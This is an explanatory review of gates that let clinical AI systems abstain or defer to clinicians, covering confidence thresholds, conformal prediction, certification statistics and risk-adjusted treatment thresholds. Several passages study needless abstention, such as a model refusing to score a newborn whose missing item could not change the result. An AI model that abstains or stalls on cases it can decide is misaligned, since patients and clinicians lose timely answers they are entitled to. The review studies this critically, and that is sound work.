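A warning can make a model abstain more often without making it better at choosing when to abstain. Suppose 50 of 100 incomplete records still support a conclusion, and a model that can't tell which ones do abstains on 30 records at random. On average, 15 of those abstentions are correct and 15 are needless. If a warning raises the number of random abstentions to 60, 30 are correct and 30 are needless. Premature conclusions fall from 35 to 20, but needless abstentions double. Assuming the model's answers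 are correct whenever the record supports a conclusion, it handles an average of 50 records properly both before and after the warning.

Real models do better than random, and the evidence that they trade performance on determinable cases for performance on undeterminable ones is weaker than the arithmetic suggests. Across all models and the three prompts without examples, performance on the two kinds of case was negatively correlated, but in the published version of the study the correlation was only −0.35 and could be due to chance.

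Telling the models how to do the calculation clearly worked. With the min–max procedure and three worked examples, accuracy rose to at least 88% on both kinds of incomplete case, although several models did slightly worse on complete ones. This suggests an even simpler gate, in which the language model only extracts facts from the notes into structured fields and a few lines of code compute the range without error. The remaining danger is that the model records "no diabetes" when the note never mentions diabetes.

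The wording of the abstention option also affects how often models choose it. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on three sets of medical multiple-choice questions. It replaced the correct answer with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance", so that the replacement was the only safe choice. On difficult cases from medical journals, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. On average, the models chose the three phrases in the same order of frequency on all three question sets.

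In another experiment, Guo and colleagues offered "I don't know" alongside "None of the Above". The models picked it in only 5% to 9% of cases on average, but its presence still changed their other choices. GPT-5.2's rate of wrong answers rose by 3 percentage points on the journal cases and fell by 2 on the exam questions. When the model reasoned step by step, the rate instead fell by 6 points on the journal cases and rose by 7 on the exam questions. Guo and colleagues suspect that training models to please users makes them less likely to express uncertainty, but they did not test this.

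These questions lacked a correct option rather than a fact about the patient, so *CLEAR* measures a different skill from *ClinDet-Bench*. It still matters to anyone building a gate in which the model chooses whether to abstain, because renaming a button from "No suitable option" to "Ask a colleague" could change how often the model abstains. The developer would have to test the system again after such a change.

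### Results from newer models

In their follow-up, Watanabe and colleagues showed five models pairs of incomplete cases and asked which contained enough information. Guessing would be wrong in 50% of pairs. With reasoning switched off, the models were wrong in 34% to 43%. At the highest reasoning setting tested, GPT-5.5 was wrong in 1.7%, Claude Opus 4.5 in 12.5%, and three smaller Qwen models in 10% to 20%.

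Watanabe and colleagues then added one relevant fact to the undeterminable case, chosen to leave it undeterminable. Claude Opus 4.5's error rate rose from 12.5% to 23.3% even with reasoning on. GPT-5.5's rose from 1.7% to 5%, a change small enough to be due to chance. With reasoning off, adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one about a drug allergy, instead made a case look less complete. The models evidently treated the amount of relevant information as a sign that it was sufficient, which the researchers call *factor coverage bias*.

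A human designer can make the same mistake by building a gate that opens when 80% of the fields are filled. That gate would withhold a recommendation for patient A, whose risk group is certain from two of the five facts, and might release one for a patient whose only missing field is the troponin result.

GPT-5.5's result suggests that a strong reasoning model can nearly master short scoring rules, at least when it knows that exactly one of two cases is determinable. Longer rules are harder to apply. *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* (Seo, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested six models on 222 invented patients, using South Korea's official rules on which cancer drugs the national insurer pays for. The models, which included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, recognised 93% to 99% of the eligible patients. They recognised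 only 45% to 70% of the patients whose eligibility could not be determined, although the prompt defined that category, and declared nearly all the rest of this group eligible.

Filling gaps accounted for 83% of the errors, much as in *ClinDet-Bench*. This time, however, instructions to check each condition step by step made no significant difference, probably because these rules don't fit in a short table. Some drugs have up to 11 conditions, and important ones appear only in subheadings or footnotes. For cancers of the uterus, which had the most complicated rules, the models together caught 17% of the undeterminable cases.

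Seo and colleagues point out that insurers and doctors interpret missing information differently. If a record mentions no earlier treatment, a doctor may reasonably infer that there was none, while an insurer wants proof. A gate needs a rule for each field on whether missing information can be taken as "no". It might be safe to assume that a patient never had a rare childhood illness if the record doesn't mention it, but not to assume that they have no penicillin allergy when the next step is to prescribe penicillin.

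### What needless abstention costs

A system that abstains too often may look safe because it rarely gives a wrong answer. In one of the benchmark's cases, a newborn had 7 points on the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess a baby's condition just after birth. Muscle tone, which could add up to 2 points, was not recorded. A score of 7 or more is normal, so the missing item could not change the conclusion, but GPT-5.2 abstained because the record was incomplete.

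Here a midwife could fill the gap in seconds by looking at the baby. In other situations, finding the missing fact takes longer or carries more risk. Watanabe and colleagues warn that unnecessary questions can harm patients in an emergency and that unnecessary invasive tests can injure them. Patient A's risk group is already certain, so a gate that waited for someone to trace an old stroke history would needlessly delay a discussion of stroke prevention.

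Letting a system ask for more information can also make it less useful. Yang and Wu first tested Qwen at 200 points in synthetic cases, where it could only give a diagnosis or abstain. It gave 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones, and abstained 63 times. They then let it request one more fact or defer to a clinician.

- Of the 105 correct diagnoses, 43 disappeared.
- Of the 32 wrong ones, 14 turned into a correct diagnosis or a deferral.
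- Of the 63 abstentions, 15 turned into a correct diagnosis.

Overall, the rate of wrong diagnoses barely changed. The facts Qwen selected were also not clearly more useful than random ones. It gave a correct diagnosis 44% of the time after receiving a fact it had selected and 38% of the time after receiving a random one, a difference that chance could explain. Whether the lost diagnoses matter depends on what replaced them. Deferring to a doctor who is free takes a few minutes, but at night in a small clinic it may mean that nobody looks at the case until morning.

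### Five reasons for giving no recommendation

Gárate and colleagues use five labels for abstentions in their antibiotic system, and these labels can help a doctor decide what to do next. The examples and next steps below are hypothetical.

| Label | Meaning | Example | Possible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | The record lacks a required fact | A woman has a suspected kidney infection, and nobody has recorded whether she has drug allergies | Ask her |
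| Unknown or unquantified risk | The rules cannot assess a risk factor | A man with pneumonia is taking an experimental drug that suppresses his immune system | Call a specialist |
| Conflicting signals | The facts trigger incompatible rules | The allergy list includes penicillin, but the notes say that the patient took it last year without trouble | Check which entry is right |
| Explicit exclusions | The system does not cover such cases | The patient is nine years old, and the rules are for adults | Use another source |
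| Conservative ambiguity | The record passes the other checks, but doubt remains | An elderly woman's breathlessness fits pneumonia and heart failure equally well | Examine her again |

More data entry would solve only the problem of missing inputs. If a hospital finds that most abstentions carry the "missing inputs" label, it can improve its forms. If most are exclusions, staff are using the system on the wrong patients.

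A case can meet the criteria for several labels at once, although Gárate and colleagues describe the labels as non-overlapping. Suppose the nine-year-old also has no allergy record. The system checks for missing inputs before it applies the exclusion rules, so the doctor might have to find out about the allergies before learning that the system doesn't cover children. Checking basic eligibility first would avoid this.

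The missing-inputs label also depends on a fixed list of required facts. The list is easy to audit, but it can make the system abstain even when the missing fact would not change the conclusion. Adding the min–max calculation would prevent some of these abstentions, though only where the clinical rules are simple enough to try every possible value of that fact.

### When the evidence supports one claim but not another

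Patient A's record is sufficient to conclude that the risk of stroke is high, but not to recommend a blood thinner, because that decision also depends on the risk of bleeding, for which there are separate scores. A gate therefore has to test the conclusion and the recommendation separately.

Sariyar (2026), in *Clinical warrant in medical LLM evaluation*, gives the example of a woman who has just had a COVID-19 vaccination and asks whether to cancel her mammogram the next day. Published evidence supports the statement that vaccination can make lymph nodes swell temporarily, which may affect the images. Whether she should wait can't be concluded from that evidence alone, because it depends on her symptoms, cancer risk and earlier scans and on the clinic's policy. Sariyar would keep the explanation, delete the advice to delay and refer her to the imaging clinic.

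He distinguishes *case sufficiency*, whether the patient information that a particular use requires is available, from *evidence adequacy*, whether the published evidence fits the population, setting, treatment, outcome and threshold for action. An accurately cited trial can still fail on evidence adequacy, for instance if it enrolled nobody over 75 and the patient is 88. His framework is a proposal with 15 constructed examples, and he has not tested whether different assessors would reach the same verdicts.

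Lin, Lin and Lin (2026), in *Evidence-Graded Decision Authorization for Safe Clinical AI*, did test a claim-by-claim gate, in breast cancer. Their system works in three steps:

1. **Extract the evidence.** It collects the facts that the patient's record contains.
2. **Grade its sufficiency.** It assesses how far those facts support a conclusion.
3. **Authorise each claim.** Rules specific to breast cancer determine which statements the system may make on that evidence.

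Suppose a biopsy shows that a tumour responds to oestrogen, but the result for HER2, a protein that some cancer drugs target, has not come back. Under such rules, the system could state the hormone result and explain its significance, but it could not recommend a drug against HER2.

Lin and colleagues compared this design with an unconstrained language model and with a model that retrieved medical documents before answering. They used 60 cases, each a snapshot taken when someone had to make a decision, and collected 1,260 outputs.

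| Measure | Unconstrained model | Document retrieval alone | Claim-by-claim gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified inferences | 48.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Appropriate refusals | 56.9% | 56.9% | 95.0% |
| Factual correctness | 69.8% | 74.5% | 96.4% |

Retrieval made the answers somewhat more factual but barely reduced unjustified inferences. That makes sense, because a guideline can describe how to treat a HER2-positive tumour but doesn't contain the patient's test result. Hospitals that buy a system because it cites its sources may therefore still get conclusions that the patient's record doesn't support.

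The gate produced a large improvement (95% confidence interval 34 to 47 percentage points), but a language model did the scoring, with calibration by experts. If the judge tends to overlook filled-in gaps, as many models do, it probably missed some unjustified inferences in all three systems, and the true rates of such inferences are higher. A more serious problem would arise if its scores favoured the cautious phrasing of the gated answers, because that would inflate the measured improvement. The model judge used by Chen and colleagues was instead too severe.

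A model acting as judge may also fail to flag doubtful scores. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) compared models with physicians as graders of clinical answers. The physicians abstained more often as the questions got harder, while the two models whose grades were closest to the physicians' never abstained.

A high rate of appropriate refusals also has to be read together with the number of needless ones. Sorting claims into only supported and unsupported may be too crude to tell the two kinds of refusal apart. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) concerns AI checks on recommendations from molecular tumour boards, meetings at which specialists choose cancer treatments based on a tumour's genetics. It uses a third label, "partially supported", for advice that deserves a qualified clinician's review. If a model marks such advice as unsupported, a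 patient with few options left could lose one that the specialists would have wanted to discuss.

Breast cancer is well suited to trying claim-by-claim rules because many treatment decisions depend on a few well-defined test results. There is no such short list for dizziness or stomach pain. Someone would have to write down which findings justify which statements, and experienced doctors might disagree about many of them.

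## Setting a confidence threshold and checking it on local cases

For open-ended diagnoses, where the min–max calculation doesn't work, a gate can estimate how likely the answer is to be right and release it only if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

### Chow's rule

Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being right. A wrong answer that gets through costs *E*, a clinician's review costs *R*, and a right answer costs nothing. On average, releasing the answer costs (1 − *p*) × *E*, while sending the case to a clinician costs *R*. Releasing is cheaper if (1 − *p*) × *E* < *R*, which is the same as

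*p* > 1 − *R*/*E*.

This is Chow's rule, from 1970. If an error is 10 times as bad as a review, the system should release only answers that are more than 90% likely to be right. If an error is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 99%. If a review takes a doctor ten minutes, a ratio of 10 equates the harm of an error with 100 minutes of the doctor's time, which may be fair for a harmless rash. A ratio of 100 equates it with about 17 hours, which is still far too little for a missed heart attack. The rule stays the same if *E* varies from patient to patient.

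*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a rule for yes/no questions, where *c* is the penalty for sending a case to review and an error has a penalty of 1. The system answers "yes" if the probability of disease is above 1 − *c*, answers "no" if it is below *c*, and otherwise sends the case to review. If *c* is 0.2, probabilities of 88% and 96% both lead to "yes". The gate can therefore work with an inexact probability, as long as it falls on the correct side of the threshold.

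The formula assumes that the clinician is always right. If the clinician would be wrong with probability *h*, the expected cost of a review is *R* + *hE*, and the threshold falls to 1 − *R*/*E* − *h*. With a cost ratio of 1 to 100 and a clinician who errs in 5% of reviewed cases, the threshold is 94% rather than 99%. A 99% threshold would send some patients to a clinician who is more likely than the system to get the diagnosis wrong.

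The rule also requires a reliable *p*. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are known exactly, which they never are in practice.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest way to get a probability is to prompt the model for one. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Just how sure are you?* with two small open models on multiple-choice questions about medical images. The table gives the results for one of them, MedGemma-4B, before any extra training.

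| Question set | Correct answers | Average gap between stated confidence and accuracy | Chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 70.5% | 15 points | 63% |
| PMC-VQA | 45.5% | 45 points | 53% |
| MedXpertQA | 23.8% | 66 points | 49% |

On the hardest set, the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. If it was overconfident throughout, its confidence averaged about 89%, while it answered fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly.

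The last two columns measure different things, and a gate needs both. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Senoglu and colleagues trained MedGemma to state better confidence values. The average gap across the three sets fell from 42 to 16 points, and the figure in the last column rose to 93% on the easiest set but only to 51% on the hardest. Larger models may do better, but a hospital would have to test that on cases like its own.

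### The curve of error against coverage

Even if the confidence percentages are wrong, their order may be useful. A hospital can rank past cases by confidence, lower the threshold step by step and record the error rate among accepted cases at each level of coverage. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* gives the error rate at four levels of coverage for a model tested on breast cancer data. The table converts these rates into errors per 1,000 cases and adds up the costs, counting each review as one unit and assuming reviewers make no errors.

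| Coverage | Accuracy among accepted cases | Errors released | Total cost if an error costs 10 | Total cost if an error costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78.7% | 213 | 2,130 | 21,300 |
| 70% | 88.6% | 79.8 | 1,098 | 8,280 |
| 50% | 93.9% | 30.5 | 805 | 3,550 |
| 30% | 96.2% | 11.4 | 814 | 1,840 |
| 0% | – | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Accepting about half of the cases is best at a ratio of 1 to 10. At 1 to 100, none of these thresholds is worth using, and clinicians should review every case.

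The 90% threshold from Chow's rule applies to each case, but the curve shows average accuracy across all accepted cases. That average is 90% at about 65% coverage, yet setting the cutoff there would accept too many answers. The answers added between 50% and 70% coverage are right only 75% of the time, so most of them should go to a clinician. The average is still high at that point because the top-ranked answers are very accurate.

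### Accuracy that comes from easy normal cases

Accuracy among accepted cases can also rise without the system getting much better at finding disease. Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, trained five copies of an image model to tell diseased from normal tissue in images of the digestive tract. They averaged the copies' predictions and deferred the images with the least certain averages. The 5,909 test images had different resolutions from the training images, to imitate a change of equipment.

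| Measure | All images | Most certain 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.683 | 0.852 |
| Specificity | 0.845 or 0.874 | 0.985 |
| Sensitivity | 0.417 or 0.461 | 0.611 |

(The article gives two figures for the specificity and sensitivity at full coverage.) Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points, mainly because the gate kept normal images that were easy to recognise. Among the images with the highest confidence scores, the model still missed 39% of the diseased ones.

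The published rates imply that roughly 525 of the 1,477 accepted images showed disease. The model called about 204 of these normal and raised only about 14 false alarms, so more than nine in ten errors among the accepted images were missed disease. About 18% of the images it called normal showed disease. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues conclude that abstention reliably sorts out confident normal cases, which is too generous if a doctor would use the "normal" answers to skip a second look. They also suggest a better way to set the threshold, by requiring a minimum sensitivity on images from the local hospital and accepting whatever coverage results.

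The model's confidence also varied by disease and was highest for severe inflammation of the oesophagus and lowest for mild ulcerative colitis, in which the bowel lining can look almost normal. A hospital that mostly looks for colitis would benefit much less from this gate than the overall accuracy suggests.

### Learned deferral

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every case sent for review. In learned deferral, the system also estimates how well a clinician would do on the case. Developers train a second model, the router, to choose between the AI and the clinician, using past cases that have a known answer, the AI's answer and a clinician's answer. *MPD²-Router* (2026) cites CoDoC, a 2023 system of this kind that improved accuracy and reduced workload in screening.

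Studies of this method have usually simulated the clinicians' answers. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real readings of 324 chest X-rays by up to ten radiologists, made with and without AI help. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists 91.9% and the radiologists with AI help 92.3%. A router that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist was right 92.0% of the time, no better than the AI alone. When the router could also send a case to a radiologist with the AI's output, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and it deferred 38% of cases.

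That is a large gain, but the best routers relied only on which of 14 findings the question was about, and adding the image didn't help. They had learned which kinds of question to hand over, but not which patients were difficult. Sun and colleagues also had to pool the radiologists' readings because different people had read different images. An individual radiologist may do poorly on cases that the pooled readings get right.

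The theory in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes, among other things, recorded expert answers and an unchanging mix of cases. It does not cover experts whose behaviour changes, and deferral itself may cause such a change. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) had 226 people classify 150 images of galaxies that a model had deferred. People who received mostly one type of galaxy made more mistakes on that type than people who received a balanced mix, possibly because they began to doubt long runs of the same answer. The participants were not doctors reading scans, but deferral also changes the mix of cases in medicine. In a set of chest X-rays, about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When three deferral methods sent roughly 10% of all cases to a human, they sent 38% to 48% of the collapsed-lung cases.

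### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* describes a simple version for a yes/no question. For each patient in a group with known diagnoses, developers calculate 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true answer. With 99 patients and a 90% target, they sort these values and take the 90th smallest. If that value is 0.7, the set for a new patient includes every answer with a probability of at least 30%. A gate can release an answer if it is the only one in the set and defer otherwise.

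The method works with any model, even a poor one, but it assumes *exchangeability*, which means the new patient comes from the same mix as the earlier ones, so that swapping them would make no statistical difference. Developers also have to count patients rather than recordings, because ten coughs from one person are not ten independent cases.

The 90% is an average over all patients, including the deferred ones. Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients are deferred because their set is "yes or no", which always contains the truth but doesn't help the doctor decide. If the sets contain the truth for 900 patients, all 100 failures are among the 600 patients with a single answer, so accuracy among accepted cases is 83%. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) corrects this by setting the gate first and then calculating the cut-off from accepted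 cases only.

The 90% is also an average over all the samples of earlier patients the developers might have drawn. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that an unlucky sample can give much worse results. The sets may also not be very informative for problems with more than two answers. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, the sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones.

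### A threshold that a hospital can certify

Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, designed a gate for hospitals that run a small model on their own computers to keep patient data in the building. In most of their tests, the model Qwen3.5-4B questioned a simulated patient, requested examinations, laboratory tests and scans, and submitted a diagnosis. The gate then works in five steps:

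1. **Hide the diagnosis.** The system removes the model's diagnosis and reasoning and keeps the history, examination findings, laboratory results and imaging. A persuasive argument for a wrong diagnosis then can't affect the rating.
2. **Rate the evidence.** The same model receives these facts and a scale of five levels, from "Not sufficient at all" to "Fully sufficient". It doesn't write an answer. The system reads the probability that the model assigns to each level.
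3. **Correct for default preferences.** A model may favour one level whatever the record contains. The system therefore asks the same question about three inputs without any content, such as an empty text. In effect, it then divides each level's probability by the one the model gives that level when there is no evidence. The levels count as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the score is their weighted average. Corrected probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60% for the top three levels would give a score of 0.875.
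4. **Fix the threshold.** The hospital decides in advance what share of cases to accept, which was half in the main tests. It scores a calibration set, a sample of its own past cases with known diagnoses, and sets the threshold at the score that lets through the top half. After that, the threshold stays frozen.
5. **Certify it.** The hospital counts the errors among the accepted calibration cases and checks whether accuracy is convincingly above a target, here 95%.

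The order of the last two steps matters. When Qiu and colleagues instead chose the threshold with the highest coverage on the calibration set, the gate missed its target on new cases much more often, because this choice fitted the threshold to chance features of the sample.

The certificate uses the one-sided Wilson lower bound, which is roughly the lowest true accuracy that is still compatible with the observed count. For *m* accepted cases, an observed accuracy *a* and *z* = 1.645 (for 95% confidence), it is

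[*a* + *z*²/2*m* − *z*√(*a*(1 − *a*)/*m* + *z*²/4*m*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*m*).

| Accepted calibration cases | Errors | Observed accuracy | Lower bound | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3 | 98.0% | 95.1% | Pass |
| 150 | 4 | 97.3% | 94.2% | Fail |
| 60 | 0 | 100% | 95.7% | Pass |
| 60 | 1 | 98.3% | 92.9% | Fail |

With fewer than 52 accepted cases, the check fails even if there are no errors. If the target were 98%, one error in 150 cases would be too many.

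If the threshold fails, the model repeats the whole consultation four more times. The system groups similar diagnoses, keeps the one with the most support and ranks cases by how well the five runs agree. It then applies the same test. If that also fails, clinicians review every case. Because a gate that falls short has two chances to pass by luck, the risk of certifying it could be as high as 10% instead of 5%.

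### Results on 1,605 cases

Qiu and colleagues divided each group of cases at random into a calibration set and a test set, and repeated this 200 times.

| Cases | Accuracy without a gate | Accuracy among the accepted half | What the protocol chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 551 with one of seven common acute conditions | 84.03% | 98.91% | One run in 196 of 200 trials |
| 599 with acute abdominal pain | 81.47% | 96.67% (five runs: 99.00%) | Five runs in 164 trials, one run in 35 |
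| 274 from nine groups of specialties | 48.18% | 55.47% | Full deferral in all 200, even with a 90% target |
| 181 with liver cancer | 92.27% | 98.90% | Full deferral in 144 trials, one run in 56 |

Among the 551 acute cases, the gate accepted only 3 of the 88 wrong diagnoses. Ranking cases by agreement between five runs gave the same accuracy but took about five times as much computation. Asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 1 worked less well, because it gave 1.0 or 0.95 in more than 60% of cases. Coverage at a 98% target therefore ranged from 40% to 60%, depending on how the researchers broke the ties.

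The protocol rarely certified a gate that then fell short of the target. It did so in no trials with the acute conditions and in 7 of 200 trials with abdominal pain. It also correctly declined to certify a gate for the cross-specialty cases. Replacing the small model with a larger one, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, raised accuracy among the accepted half of those cases to 86.13%, still well below the target.

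With a criterion this strict, a small department could be unable to certify a good gate. In the liver result, only one of the 91 accepted diagnoses was wrong, but each calibration set contained just 60 accepted cases, so the outcome depended largely on whether that one error was among them.

The 98.91% covers only the final diagnosis. The model also used a prescribing tool in 93% of these consultations, but nobody scored the prescriptions. The same small model played the doctor and the patient, rated the evidence and judged the diagnoses. A larger model agreed with its verdicts in 99.46% of the acute cases, so the judging was probably sound there. However, real patients describe their symptoms less neatly than a simulated one. The study checked the "evidence sufficiency" score against correct diagnoses. Unlike the min–max calculation, a high score doesn't prove that the missing facts couldn't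 change the conclusion.

It is also unclear how much it matters how the score is computed. In 30 paired comparisons of confidence signals, no difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The certification step would work with any score that ranks cases well.

### Errors that repetition can and cannot cure

If a model gets a case right in 80% of independent runs, the majority of five runs is right 94% of the time, but if it gets the case right in only 10% of runs, the majority is right less than 1% of the time. Taking the majority makes the model's usual answer more likely to be the final one, whether or not that answer is correct.

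One of the abdominal cases had an *unstable* error. The patient had gallstones and an inflamed gallbladder, but the ultrasound showed only some of the typical signs. The model diagnosed biliary colic (pain from gallstones without inflammation) in the first run and gave the right answer in the other four. The evidence score was high (0.853) because all the necessary facts were present. A gate that checks only the evidence can't detect that the model reaches different diagnoses from the same facts.

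When Qiu and colleagues removed information from the liver cancer records, the model made *stable* errors in distinguishing cancer of the liver cells from cancer of the bile ducts inside the liver.

| Information in the record | Accuracy among the accepted half |
|---|---|
| Everything available before surgery | 98.90% |
| Imaging findings without the radiologist's conclusion | 94.51% |
| No imaging at all | 84.62% |

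Several of the accepted patients each got the same wrong diagnosis in most of the five runs. Every run used the same incomplete record, so the missing scan affected all of them in the same way. In these cases, agreement between runs is falsely reassuring, and the useful next step is to get the scan.

These figures come from a test in which every record lacked imaging and the gate still accepted the top-scoring half. An isolated gap may be less dangerous, since five of the complete records happened to contain no imaging report and none scored high enough to be accepted. The danger is greater in a department where scans are routinely missing when the model runs, because a threshold set to accept the top half of such records would accept many patients with poor evidence.

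Even the complete records make the model look better than it is. Overall, it was no more accurate than a simple rule that searched the imaging reports for cancer terms, so it may mostly have been repeating the radiologist's conclusion.

In the cross-specialty cases, by contrast, the wrong answers often varied between runs. Of 225 cases with five complete runs, 31 were misdiagnosed every time, and 23 of those received five different diagnoses. For a patient with tuberculosis of the nervous system, three runs obtained a positive test for the bacterium and still diagnosed something else. When runs disagree like this, a gate can treat the disagreement as a sign of doubt and defer the case, but voting among the wrong answers cannot produce the right diagnosis.

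### When the patients change

A certificate applies to the mix of patients the hospital used to obtain it. When Qiu and colleagues added more liver patients, including many with the rarer bile duct cancer, accuracy among accepted cases fell from 98.90% to 88.33%. In their simulations, this accuracy approached or fell below the 95% target once bile duct cancers made up 20% or more of cases. Their usual share is 10% to 15%, but a specialist centre with unusual referrals could easily see more.

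New equipment can have the same effect. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues found that the most certain quarter of answers were all correct when the test images had the same range of resolutions as the training images, but only 85% were correct when the resolutions differed. Part of that drop probably reflects less training, because the model tested on different resolutions had learned from only 837 images. Adjusting the confidence values using some of the new images reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 17 points to 4. It didn't make the model any better at telling diseased from normal images, so the corrected gate would have more accurate confidence values but would have to defer more cases.

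Conformal prediction loses its guarantee in the same circumstances. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) applied models for chronic kidney disease to another hospital's patients. The prediction sets should have contained the right answer for 90% of these patients but contained it for only 22% to 25%. Two of the models gave nearly every patient a single answer, so their output appeared certain even though it was wrong about three quarters of the time. Correcting for the differences between populations may not be enough. In a pancreatic cancer study, *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, the sets from all four methods contained the right answer for at most about 85% of a new group of patients, against a target of 95%, even with such a correction.

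A drop that large is at least a clear warning that the model no longer fits the hospital's patients. But the hospital can detect the drop only after someone has established the true diagnoses, which is less likely to happen for accepted cases that no clinician reviewed.

### Who gets deferred

Ali, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, tested a gate on 5,000 notes in three languages about bone, joint and muscle problems. The gate deferred a case if the model's confidence was below 60%, if the symptoms didn't support the category or if the language of the note looked unreliable.

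| Language | Accuracy without the gate | Deferred | Accuracy among accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73.2% | 25% | 85.4% |
| Hindi | 71.8% | 28% | 84.6% |
| Punjabi | 69.5% | 30% | 83.2% |

The gate narrowed the accuracy gap between English and Punjabi notes from 3.7 to 2.2 points, but patients with Punjabi notes had to wait for a clinician more often. One reason may be the language check, which defers notes to a clinician if they mix scripts or spell words in the wrong alphabet.

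Deferred patients may get better care than the others if a good doctor looks at the case within the hour, but they get worse care if review takes two weeks. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes the result as a two-track process, in which some people get decisions made with AI help and others get unaided ones. The split is unlikely to be random, because risk estimates are less certain for people whose characteristics were rare in the data used to build the model (*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*).

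A stricter threshold can make accepted answers more accurate overall but less accurate for one group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found this pattern, especially where models relied on misleading shortcuts. Suppose a model is right about 60 of 100 patients in a small group, but a shortcut makes it very confident about the 40 it gets wrong. A strict threshold might accept all 40 errors and only 20 of the right answers, reducing the group's accuracy from 60% to 33%. In the same study, when models were trained to be about equally accurate for every group before any deferral, raising the threshold improved accuracy for all groups.

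A hospital can look for this problem by certifying the gate separately for each group, but this can require an impractical number of cases. A group needs at least 52 accepted cases without an error to pass a 95% target. If the gate accepts half of all cases, the group needs 104 calibration cases. If the group makes up 5% of patients, a random sample would need about 2,080 cases, while the calibration sets in the study by Qiu and colleagues had between 120 and 300. The hospital could deliberately collect extra cases from the group. Until it has them, it can defer all of these patients or rely on a certificate that provides very little evidence about how the gate performs for them.

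## Adjusting the conditions to the risk for the patient

When a hospital certifies a single threshold, it applies the same standard to a harmless rash and a possible heart attack. A gate can instead demand more or less evidence depending on the risk for the patient. People use the word "risk" for at least four things, which for the 58-year-old man with chest pain are:

- *The chance of disease.* Without a troponin result, he could be in the HEART score group with a risk of about 1% or in the one with about 12%.
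- *The severity of a wrong action.* Missing a heart attack would be far worse than sending him to hospital needlessly.
- *The cost of delay.* If an artery is blocked, heart muscle dies while he waits for an answer.
- *His own vulnerability.* If he had a bleeding disorder, the usual drugs for a heart attack would be more dangerous for him than for most patients.

Two cases can both be labelled "high risk" even though a delay would do much more harm in one than in the other. A mole that may be cancerous is a severe problem, but waiting a few days usually makes little difference, so a system can withhold its opinion and refer the patient to a dermatologist. If a system withholds its opinion on a possible stroke for a few hours, the patient could lose the ability to speak.

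*Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, lists both wrong and delayed information as hazards. On that view, a gate can create a hazard by withholding a recommendation.

### When a probability justifies treatment

Doctors rarely wait for certainty before they treat. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, explain the classic way to calculate how likely a disease must be when no further test is available. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease, *B* the net benefit of treating someone who has it and *H* the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. On average, treatment gains *p* × *B* and loses (1 − *p*) × *H*. It is worthwhile if the gain is larger, which is the same as

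*p* > *H*/(*H* + *B*).

This formula compares the harms of the two ways of treating a patient wrongly, while Chow's rule compares the harm of an error with the burden of a review.

Suppose a patient with a swollen leg has a 30% chance of a blood clot, and the doctor is considering a blood thinner. If the drug does 1 unit of harm to someone without a clot and 4 units of good to someone with one, the threshold for treatment is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, and the patient should get it. In a frail patient who falls often and bleeds easily, needless treatment might do 4 units of harm. The threshold is then 4/(4 + 4), or 50%, so a patient with the same 30% chance should not get the drug.

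Frailty doesn't always raise the threshold, because a frail patient may also be more likely to die of an untreated clot. If the benefit rises from 4 units to 16 while the harm rises from 1 to 4, the threshold stays at 20%. A gate that required more certainty for everyone over 80 would leave some of them without treatment they need.

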